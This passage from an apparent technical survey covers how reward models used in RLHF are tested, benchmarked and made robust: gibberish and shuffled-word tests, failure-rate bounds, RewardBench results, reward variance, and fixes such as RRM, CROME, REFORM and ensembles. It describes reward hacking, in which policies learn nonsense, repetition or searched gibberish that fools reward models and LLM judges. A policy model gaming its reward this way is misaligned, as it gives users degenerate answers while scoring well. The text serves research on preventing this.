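Tests should always compare a response's score with that of a sound answer to the same prompt, not with a fixed threshold. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in half of one dataset, it kept 46% to 60% of those in a related dataset for five of six reward models.

A test is more informative if it records the size of each margin as well as the winner. If sound answers usually beat shuffled words by 6 points but sometimes by only 0.2, a policy may need little optimisation to find a shuffled response that wins. The score should also fall steadily as more tokens are inserted into a response. If it stays flat, that is a warning sign, even if the sound answer always wins by a small margin.

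Developers should also choose nonsense that suits the reward model's training data. If that data favoured JSON, they should test shuffled words and random tokens inside braces as well, because a favoured format can earn a high score even when the text is meaningless. For Branwen's tunes, the obvious additions are one note repeated to the length limit and a loop of two notes that never appeared in the ratings. A small reward model takes little compute to retrain, so developers could also retrain it with several random seeds and repeat the test each time, since reward models that agree on ordinary comparisons can disagree on unfamiliar text.

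Simple tests like these catch real faults. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a filter for a humour reward. The filter was meant to pass surprising replies, and it measured surprise by comparing numerical representations of text. It was not a reward model trained on comparisons. It passed 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies with their words shuffled. Adding a fluency check blocked the shuffled replies but also rejected some witty ones, and the project adopted neither version.

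The shortest responses in the table are more realistic than they look. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that language models acting as judges could accept answers that contained only a symbol or a phrase that opens a chain of reasoning, with no solution. Those judges compared each answer with a reference solution, so the finding may not apply to a reward model that outputs a score.

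### How much a clean result allows

Suppose the sound answer wins in all 300 independent trials of one kind of nonsense. The true failure rate p could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, and the largest rate that would produce such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

For n = 300, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1%. The table shows what such limits would allow in a best-of-1,000 sample if the trials were random draws from the policy's own responses:

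| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Bad candidates expected among 1,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 | 5% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may be much lower. Still, 300 trials without an error are consistent with the reward model wrongly scoring about ten responses in a sample of 1,000 above a sound answer, and any of those ten could get the highest score.

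A test on handmade nonsense measures how often the reward model fails on that kind of text, not how often it fails on random draws from a policy's responses, which may rarely include such text. If 2% of a policy's responses consisted of shuffled words and up to 1% of those beat a sound answer, the expected number of bad candidates among 1,000 responses would be at most 0.2. To measure the failure rate in use, a developer would have to sample responses from the policy at random, have people judge them, and count the bad ones that outscore a sound answer. That rate would apply only to the policy at the time of sampling, since reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common.

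The trials also have to be independent. Testing six kinds of nonsense on each of 50 prompts gives 300 trials, but if a prompt's sound answer scores unusually high, all six of its trials will probably succeed. In the extreme case, where the six trials for each prompt always have the same result, the test has only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit is 5.8%.

### Failures that nobody listed

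A larger sample can't help with kinds of nonsense that the developer never included, because the limit of 3/n applies only to the kind of text the trials came from. In the gibberish study mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. Random gibberish scored −3.4 on average and never beat a reference answer written by GPT-5, so the model would have passed a test on random tokens perfectly. Yet a learned search produced gibberish that scored 43.8 on average, and all 800 of those responses beat their reference answers. For comparison, two of the reference answers scored about 29 and 31.

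Searching for cases where two reward models disagree can extend testing beyond a written list without training an attacker. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) starts with a large pool of unlabelled prompts, collects responses from many language models, and selects the cases on which two reward models disagree most. A judge then needs to review only those cases, and in each one at least one reward model is probably badly wrong.

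The method selects contentious cases, so the share of errors among them is not an overall failure rate. It also takes its responses from ordinary language models, so it cannot find strings that no such model would write. Like the attacks of Bukharin and colleagues, it misses any nonsense that both reward models score highly.

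## Whether test scores predict failure in use

Developers usually compare reward models by their pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. This measure weights every pair equally, but selection depends mostly on the highest-scoring responses. The reward model in the earlier example ranked the worst 1% of responses above all the others. It had 98% accuracy, but best-of-100 sampling with it gave responses at the 37th percentile of quality on average.

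A reward model can also have low accuracy and still select well. Suppose it ranks the best 10% of responses correctly but puts the other 90% below them in random order. It then orders only about 60% of random pairs correctly, because in 81% of pairs both responses come from the lower 90%. If it reverses the order of the lower 90%, accuracy drops to 19%, far worse than guessing. Best-of-100 selection reaches the 99th percentile in both cases.

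Real reward models are less peculiar than these, so accuracy could still be a useful guide to how they perform in use. Researchers check this by testing many reward models, using each one to select responses or train a policy, and comparing the results.

### RewardBench and its successor

The first widely used public test was *RewardBench* (2024). It has 2,985 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected response, in four categories: chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. It includes pairs of correct and faulty programs, and requests that a model should or should not refuse. Its designers did not compare the scores with the quality of policies trained using the reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) made that comparison and found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training. The leading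 scores are now close to the maximum, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026).

RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% from people's unpublished conversations with chatbots. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are two responses. The six domains are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a wider gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

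Some of the 20-point drop in scores from the old test to the new comes from this format. By the same calculation as for RMGAP, a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs would pick the right response out of four only 78% of the time. More than half of the drop could therefore occur even if the new questions were no harder.

The focus domain comes closest to testing for irrelevant text. One prompt is a question about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response describes the environmental effects instead. The best reward model on the benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 98.4 in this domain. But the wrong responses are fluent answers to slightly different questions, so doing well in this domain doesn't show that a reward model would give gibberish a low score.

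### Good predictions for best-of-n, poor ones for training

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-n sampling. For each prompt, each reward model picked one of 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The prompts came from seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, factual recall and other skills. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average scores of their chosen responses on the seven benchmarks. Scores in RewardBench 2's Focus domain were less predictive, which the researchers attributed to the seven benchmarks not measuring the skill that domain tests.

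Best-of-16 sampling is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats by the usual formula. The reward model that ranks the worst 1% of responses highest would select one of them only 15% of the time, so this experiment could easily miss rare, large errors.

The researchers also used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. The table shows the range within each group of reward models.

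| Reward models | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, familiar prompts | 76.2–85.9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, different training prompts | 87.1–88.3 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.6–89.3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu, flipped labels | 21.9–67.9 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

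Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72. Without the three that the researchers deliberately spoiled with flipped labels, it is −0.72. For the remaining 14, the correlation with best-of-16 results is 0.66. The benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but among reasonable ones, higher scores tended to go with worse PPO results. Of these 14, the five with the highest scores on the original RewardBench all trained worse policies than the other nine.

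The negative correlation comes from the five reward models that did not match the policy's base model or its training prompts. Among the nine that did match, benchmark scores ranged over 19 points, but scores after PPO ranged over only 1.2. The mismatch in base models was small, since Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained from the same pretrained Llama model. Lowering the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not remove the gap.

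Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, which may contribute to the problem, but they do not establish the cause. The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among Tulu's original responses, so the problem probably arose as training changed the policy. The researchers advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished model.

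Even the nine similar results provide little evidence about stability. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best intermediate checkpoint over a range of settings, so a run that peaked and then collapsed could look as good as one that stayed at its peak.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason why accuracy can fail to predict training results. Take a simple policy that stores a separate number, called a logit, for every response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Without a KL penalty, training changes the logit of response y at the rate

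π(y) · [r(y) − r̄],

where π(y) is the response's probability and r̄ is the policy's average score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but this rate depends on the gaps between them. Suppose three likely responses of increasing quality score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The order is perfect, but training starts 50 times more slowly than with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Rescaling would help only if unlikely responses did not already take up the rest of the scale.

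Reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses, limits how quickly training can raise the average reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise it by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over prompts. A thousandfold reduction in variance thus makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly, if the inaccurate model scores a good response much higher than all others.

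The main experiment used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. The researchers trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied the share of prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own responses. The other comparisons used responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward model kept the gold reward's ranking but squeezed the scores closer together. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before measuring variance.

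| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The rise in gold reward after one pass through the training prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first few passes, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the gold reward, which had a variance of only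 0.256.

The negative correlations depend heavily on the squeezed reward model, which the researchers built to make their point. The other five reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so they can't show which of the two matters. They do show that accuracy on unfamiliar test data can be misleading. The model with the highest UltraFeedback accuracy of the five, 76.2%, was the least accurate on text from the policy it had to train. The researchers found that reward models of this kind were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimisation.

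High variance in a reward model's scores speeds up training toward whatever the model scores highly, including nonsense. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but did not raise the gold reward the most. Which of the four worked best also depended on the policy, so a single leaderboard can't rank reward models correctly for every policy.

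Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so narrowing the gaps between them doesn't change which response it picks, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This helps explain why benchmarks predict the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning.

### Lessons from evaluation metrics

Researchers in translation and summarisation scored generated text automatically for years before reward models became common. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that research on these metrics and research on reward models have rediscovered each other's problems. Early researchers trained text generators directly on metrics that counted the words shared with a reference text. The generators learned to produce relevant words but not fluent sentences. Metrics that compared meaning instead of words greatly reduced the problem.

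People who study metrics distinguish segment-level tests, which measure how well a metric ranks individual outputs, from system-level tests, which measure how well it ranks whole systems by their average scores. A metric can do well on one and badly on the other. Gehrmann classes RewardBench 2 as closer to a system-level test, but the benchmark compares individual responses to the same prompt, which better fits Gehrmann's own description of the segment level.

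A system-level test that ranks successive checkpoints of one policy would be a good way to detect overoptimisation. When gold reward falls while proxy reward rises, the reward model is ranking later checkpoints above earlier, better ones. Benchmarks made of single responses from many different language models do not measure this.

Averaging across subjects can also hide a weakness. Gehrmann cites a result from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that pessimistic summaries of a reward model's performance are better than its average at predicting how well trained policies perform. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a visual reward model for robots that scored well overall but poorly on the cases that optimisation made more common.

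Gehrmann also tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on a reward model benchmark. On difficult translations from English into Chinese, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, it was right only 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. A small specialised network can therefore beat a much larger general one on some tasks, though this test did not involve optimising against CometKiwi's scores.

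### What the 2026 studies add

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tried to make accuracy a better predictor of how well a reward model works in training. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever a rejected response outscores the preferred one. Their harm-aware version ignores the error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average for that prompt, because training seldom makes such responses more likely. They used 13 reward models to train each of four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and measured the rise in gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted this rise better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the rise stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

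Their theory also applies to rare nonsense. In a simplified setting, they prove that reward errors on responses the initial policy hardly ever produces have little effect for a limited time. But as training continues, responses must be exponentially rarer for the guarantee to hold. With the largest possible errors and feature vectors of length 1, guaranteeing that the policy stays within 1% of one trained on the true reward requires an initial probability below about 5 × 10⁻⁷ after one unit of training time, and below 2 × 10⁻²⁴ after five. The bound is conservative, but it offers little assurance about long runs.

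*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The judges scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2 and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each judge. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with the first judge and collapsed with the second. Bukharin and colleagues had seen a milder version of this with RewardBench accuracies of 83.3% and 84.0%.

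Lai and colleagues then used a stronger language model to check the reasons behind the correct verdicts. On RewardBench 2, the reasons did not match the reference explanation for 20.1% of the first judge's correct verdicts and 36.7% of the second's. Across all the judges they tested, ordinary accuracy correlated with the trained policies' results at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A score that required both the right verdict and the right reasons correlated with those results at 0.92 to 0.96.

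The contrast depends heavily on the judge whose policy collapsed. For the other six judges, the published RewardBench 2 scores give correlations of 0.66 for accuracy and 0.81 for the stricter score. Checking reasons still looks useful, but you can't do it with a reward model that returns only a number.

Raychev and colleagues found a larger reversal in their fiction experiments. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with judges that answered immediately had higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Separately, training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with the improved judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By the same step, the policy trained with the untrained judge had reached 542.

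Like the judges that did better, the 32-billion-parameter judge that produced these ratings answers immediately, so it may favour the same kinds of responses. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive.

Specialised benchmarks have not solved the problem either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) predicted results better than two alternatives, but its rank correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogue, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The significance levels imply that the comparison used only nine reward models, far too few to distinguish 0.70 from 0.63. The study also scored replies by their similarity to a reference reply, which is a weak measure of good counselling.

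### Measurements closer to use

None of these benchmarks reliably predicts what will happen in reinforcement learning, so a developer has to test the reward model on the policy it will train. A cheap starting point is to plot gold reward against n. For each prompt, the policy writes N responses, and the developer ranks them by proxy score from 1 (lowest) to N. In a random draw of n of them, the response with rank i is the highest with probability

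C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold rewards with these weights gives the expected best-of-n result for every n from a single set of samples. The set should be much larger than the largest n of interest, because at n = N the result rests on one response per prompt. The curve should also extend well beyond 16, since it can rise at first and fall later.

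A reward model with good best-of-n results can still lead to an unstable training run. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models gave similar best-of-n results, but the policy soon deteriorated under PPO with two of them.

The next measurement should therefore use the trained policy's own outputs, as *EvoRS* (2026) also recommends. A developer can run a short training experiment past the intended stopping point, save checkpoints, and ask people to compare early and late responses to the same prompts without knowing which is which. If the reward model increasingly favours the late responses while people favour the early ones, overoptimisation has begun. The developer has to repeat this test when the policy or the training settings change, but it measures the failure directly and needs no gold reward model.

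People should also read the highest-scoring samples. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses to each of 100 prompts, and the reward model again puts the worst 1% on top. A person who reads 100 random responses will find about one bad one, while a person who reads the top-scoring response to each prompt, also 100 in total, will find that nearly all are bad. Repeated notes or missing spaces are obvious at a glance, but fluent false answers take more expertise to catch. People should also read top-scoring samples from late checkpoints, because the original policy may never write the kind of nonsense that later checkpoints produce.

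## Changes to training that reduce the failure

A developer who finds nonsense among a reward model's top-scoring responses can add comparisons to the training data, combine the scores of several reward models, or change the loss and the form of the score. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly on reward models with billions of parameters and mostly with benchmarks of fluent text.

### Adding comparisons

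Ordinary comparisons rarely include irrelevant or incoherent text. The methods RRM, CROME and REFORM create more comparisons from existing ones, without new human labels. The table applies them to an invented pair. The prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" The preferred response (P) is "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water", and the rejected response (R) is "Boil it for a while, until it seems done".

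| Method | Added comparison | Label |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | P against "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | P wins |
| RRM | R against "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | R wins |
| RRM | "Canberra is the capital of Australia" against "A sonnet has fourteen lines" | Tie |
| CROME | P against "Boil it for two minutes, then cool it in cold water" | P wins |
| CROME | R against "Boil it for about ten minutes, until it seems done" | New response wins |
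| CROME | P against R, under the prompt "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" | Tie |
| REFORM | R against "Ten minutes at a boil, then cold water", if the reward model scored R higher | New response wins |
| REFORM | P against "Boil it for a good long while, until it seems perfectly done", if the reward model scored P lower | P wins |

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, borrow responses from other prompts. Each prompt keeps its own two responses and receives four more, the preferred and rejected responses to two other prompts. These six responses form 15 pairs, 14 of them new. In eight of the new pairs, only one response was written for the prompt, and that response wins. The other six pairs consist of two borrowed responses, and these count as ties. For a reward model that outputs scores, the loss for a tie with score difference Δ is

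−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ),

which is lowest when Δ is zero.

In the earlier JSON example, every preferred response was sensible JSON and every rejected one was sensible prose. Suppose the reward model has a third feature, equal to 1 when a response belongs to its prompt. Each prompt now has one comparison in which JSON beats prose, and four ties between borrowed JSON and borrowed prose. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so JSON wins the equivalent of three comparisons out of five. The weight on braces therefore settles near log(3/2), or 0.41, instead of growing without limit. The weight on belonging to the prompt keeps growing.

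The weight on sense still doesn't change, because every borrowed response makes sense. Gibberish in braces now scores lower than sensible prose only if the network represents gibberish as not belonging to the prompt. This is plausible for random tokens but less so for a string built from the prompt's own words.

RRM also assumes that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer. If the rejected response is gibberish, the method trains the reward model to score gibberish above a sensible answer to another question. A developer with many degenerate rejected responses would do better to compare only the preferred responses with answers to other questions.

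Liu, Xiong and colleagues started with 700,000 comparisons and Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Their model reads both responses together and predicts the winner instead of scoring each response separately. To keep the training set manageable, they ran a first version of the model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The final set had 2.4 million comparisons, so training takes about 3.4 times as long.

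RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, gaining 14 points on the harder chat questions but losing 4 on reasoning. It had a larger effect on selection. When the standard model picked the best of 64 responses, its choices averaged 2,992 characters and, after a statistical correction for length, won 40.5% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers. RRM's choices averaged 1,770 characters and won 62.8%. The ties contributed little, since a policy trained without them did almost as well.

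The researchers also planted a surface pattern by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the preferred responses. They retrained both models and added the same phrase to some of the policy's responses. RRM preferred responses with the phrase less often than the standard model did. Borrowing helps here because a borrowed response that contains the phrase is labelled as the rejected one. Bukharin and colleagues also found RRM's borrowed responses effective.

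### Rewriting one attribute at a time

Borrowed responses differ from the originals in almost every way, so a reward model learns only a coarse sense of relevance from them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROME, a method that makes smaller changes. A language model names five attributes that matter to quality, such as accuracy, then rewrites responses to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. CROME creates ties by placing two responses under an unrelated prompt, where neither is a good answer.

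The researchers trained standard reward models, RRM and CROME on about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. CROME first generated roughly ten times as many rewrites, then filtered them in the same way as RRM, which left a training set about 3.5 times the original size. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss:

| Base model | Standard | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
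| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

RRM helped the smallest model much less than the others, while CROME improved it by 7 points. On the harder chat questions, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 38% to 49% with RRM and to 54% with CROME, which is only slightly better than chance. The 2-billion-parameter results come from single training runs, so small differences between them may not replicate.

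Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt reWordBench, the test with altered prompts and responses, because its data were not public. The standard 9-billion-parameter model scored 61.5% on it, RRM 65.7% and CROME 69.8%. On held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, the three scored within a point of one another, with CROME lowest, so an ordinary held-out test would have shown none of the improvement. Much of the gain on altered text comes from better general accuracy, since the drop in score from RewardBench to reWordBench shrank only from 17.7 points to 15.7.

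In a safety test, reward models that compare two responses directly chose one of n replies to each harmful request. With the standard model, the share of chosen replies that complied rose from 32.8% at n = 2 to 42.1% at n = 32. With CROME, it rose from 32.2% to 39.4%. Choosing from more replies made the results worse with both models, but less so with CROME.

CROME's rewrites require many calls to a language model, and its accuracy depends on their quality. When the researchers used the open Gemma 3 27B to write them instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, reWordBench accuracy for the version of CROME that compares two responses fell from 72.7% to 67.9%, still above RRM's 64.7%. Some of CROME's advantage must therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge, which RRM does not use.

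CROME's ties and Wu and colleagues' penalty on score differences between paraphrases both discourage the reward model from rewarding surface patterns, but neither trains it to score nonsense low. A tie under the wrong prompt trains the model to score two irrelevant answers equally, but not to score either below a relevant one. CROME can train the model to do that only through rewrites that make a response less relevant, and all its rewrites are meant to be fluent.

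### Training on the reward model's own mistakes

RRM and CROME add comparisons without asking where a particular reward model goes wrong. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for its mistakes with a method called REFORM. To find bad responses with high scores, they first train a policy on comparisons with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step the policy proposes its k most likely next tokens, and the search picks the one that maximises

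r(x, partial response) + α log π(next token).

The second term keeps the text fluent. To find good responses with low scores, the search uses a normally trained policy and minimises the reward instead. The published formula for this case still adds the log-probability term. Minimising that sum would favour unlikely tokens, so the plus sign is presumably a misprint.

REFORM applies the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work by Pathmanathan had found to be especially influential. It keeps a new response only if the reward model wrongly ranks it against the other response in the original pair. For one dataset of replies labelled for harmlessness, this added two new pairs for each one selected. The training set grew by 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, compared with 340,296 in RRM's version.

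The researchers tested reward models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on responses that were padded, contained repeated or misspelt harmful phrases, or had harmful words in capitals. REFORM usually lost less accuracy than the standard model or RRM, with capitals the main exception. For the smaller model, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had only 512 test pairs, so drops of that size could easily be due to chance.

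REFORM takes less compute than the adversarial retraining of Bukharin and colleagues because it doesn't need reinforcement learning to train an attacker. But it relies on the policy to write responses of known quality. If a policy trained on reversed labels writes a good answer, REFORM will label it as bad. The search also considers only likely tokens, so it should find repetition and padding more readily than gibberish that a language model is unlikely to write.

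### Combining several small reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) provides most of the evidence about very small reward models. It repeats the experiments of Gao and colleagues with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, supplied the gold reward. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 46,000 comparisons. In half of the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

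Each ensemble had five reward models built on the same pretrained network. They differed only in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. The researchers combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or

R = mean − λ · variance.

Suppose five reward models score a sensible reply and a repetitive one as follows, and λ is 0.5:

| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − λ · variance |
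|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible reply | 3, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Repetitive reply | 9, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 1 | −1.6 |

One badly mistaken model is enough to give the repetitive reply the higher mean score, but the sensible reply scores higher when the models' scores are combined by taking the lowest or by penalising variance.

Best-of-n selection used 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, with n up to 12,500. The ensembles ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than the average single reward model's when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. With wrong labels, quality still fell eventually when the ensemble used its members' mean score, but not when it used their lowest score or penalised variance between their scores.

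The next table shows how often an ensemble's result had a higher gold reward than a single reward model's, with 25% of labels reversed:

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-12,500, mean | Best-of-12,500, variance penalty | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 63.1% |

Ensembles therefore helped at every size. But under PPO, the mean of five 7-million-parameter models won only 50.8% of the time, no better than one model alone. This is probably because PPO can keep moving the policy towards whatever one faulty member overrates. In runs with 44-million-parameter models and noisy labels, disagreement among the members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty.

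Under PPO, the lowest score and the variance penalty did not fully prevent overoptimisation on their own, but they did with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which also held back the policy's improvement.

Coste and colleagues illustrate their results with sample answers from a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy named the right one, then repeatedly called it a major hub in nearly identical sentences. Its analogy for cloud computing became similarly repetitive about the future of technology. The researchers concluded that the reward model had learned to favour long answers regardless of their content.

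The ensemble policies still repeated themselves, but much less. One used the phrase "access the data quickly and easily" four times in one answer. Another explained that "the sky is the sky". Two ensemble policies placed Seattle's airport 43 and 70 miles from the city, when it is about 14 miles away. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters will get many facts wrong, and a small reward model can do little to correct them. The samples support the claim that ensembles reduce degenerate repetition, but not that they make answers reliable.

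The experiment may also overstate the benefit of ensembles. The reward models trained on the data for five passes, which makes memorisation more likely when a quarter of the labels are wrong, so part of the benefit may come from reducing overfitting that a single pass would have avoided. The gold model also both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the two differed only where labels had been randomly reversed. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used a separate judge, found errors shared by all members of an ensemble.

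### Several scoring layers on one network

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much computation to train and run as one model. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduce this computation in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* by attaching three scoring layers to a single network with 1.3 billion parameters. Each extra layer adds a few thousand parameters. They train the policy with PPO on the lowest of the three scores. A 6.7-billion-parameter model supplies the gold reward.

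Averaged over three seeds, the policy trained with the shared network reached a gold reward similar to that of a policy trained with three separate reward models, and avoided the later decline seen with a single reward model. The shared network also took less compute to train, because it needed one pass through the data instead of three.

The shared network limits what disagreement can reveal. If h is the network's representation of a prompt and response, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two scoring layers, their scores differ by

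r₁ − r₂ = (w₁ − w₂) · h(x, y),

apart from a constant. If the network represents gibberish in braces almost exactly like good JSON, the scoring layers will disagree no more about one than about the other. Separate networks have at least some chance of representing the gibberish differently, especially if their pretraining differed. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which disagreement between layers on a shared network was only weakly related to actual error. They suggest that the summarisation tasks in that work may explain the difference from their own results.

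### Learning how much better a response is

The Bradley–Terry loss treats slight and overwhelming preferences alike. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead trains reward models on graded judgements. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this reduced the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. The average margin by which the wrong response outscored the right one fell from 3.8 points to 0.5, and the largest fell from about 20 to less than 2.5. The drop in the number of errors is clear evidence of improvement, but the smaller margins are harder to interpret, because halving all of a reward model's scores would also halve the margins without changing any rankings.

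Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, use a large language model as a teacher to grade the responses. If s is the teacher's score, the main part of the loss is

[(r_preferred − r_rejected) − (s_preferred − s_rejected)]².

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss has a minimum at a finite margin. In the JSON example, the weight on braces would stop growing once it matched how much better the teacher rated JSON, and it would go to zero if the teacher rated JSON no better. The weight on sense would still be untrained.

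RM-Distiller's teacher also corrects rejected responses with as few edits as possible. One rejected answer recommends L[0] for the last element of a Python list, and the corrected version changes only the index to L[-1]. Since the two answers share their length and wording, a reward model can't distinguish them by style. The approach resembles CROME's upgrades, but the teacher fixes whatever is wrong instead of changing one attribute at a time.

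The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on data from 10,000 prompts. With a 14-billion-parameter teacher and no existing labels, RM-Distiller scored 80.2% on RewardBench, compared with 71.8% for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. On RM-Bench's Hard level, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 19.8% to 34.6%, still much worse than guessing. With existing labelled comparisons, ordinary training reached 43.2% on Hard and RM-Distiller reached 40.5%. The choice of comparisons therefore mattered more than the training method for resisting style.

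### Keeping the language model's knowledge

Training can damage the sense of coherence that a reward model inherits, because the scoring layer's random starting weights at first push the layers below in partly arbitrary directions. Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2024, hidden-state regularisation. They kept the original layer that predicts tokens alongside the new scoring layer, and trained both on the same internal representation. In its simplest form, the loss is

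(1 − α) · preference loss − α · log P(preferred response | prompt).

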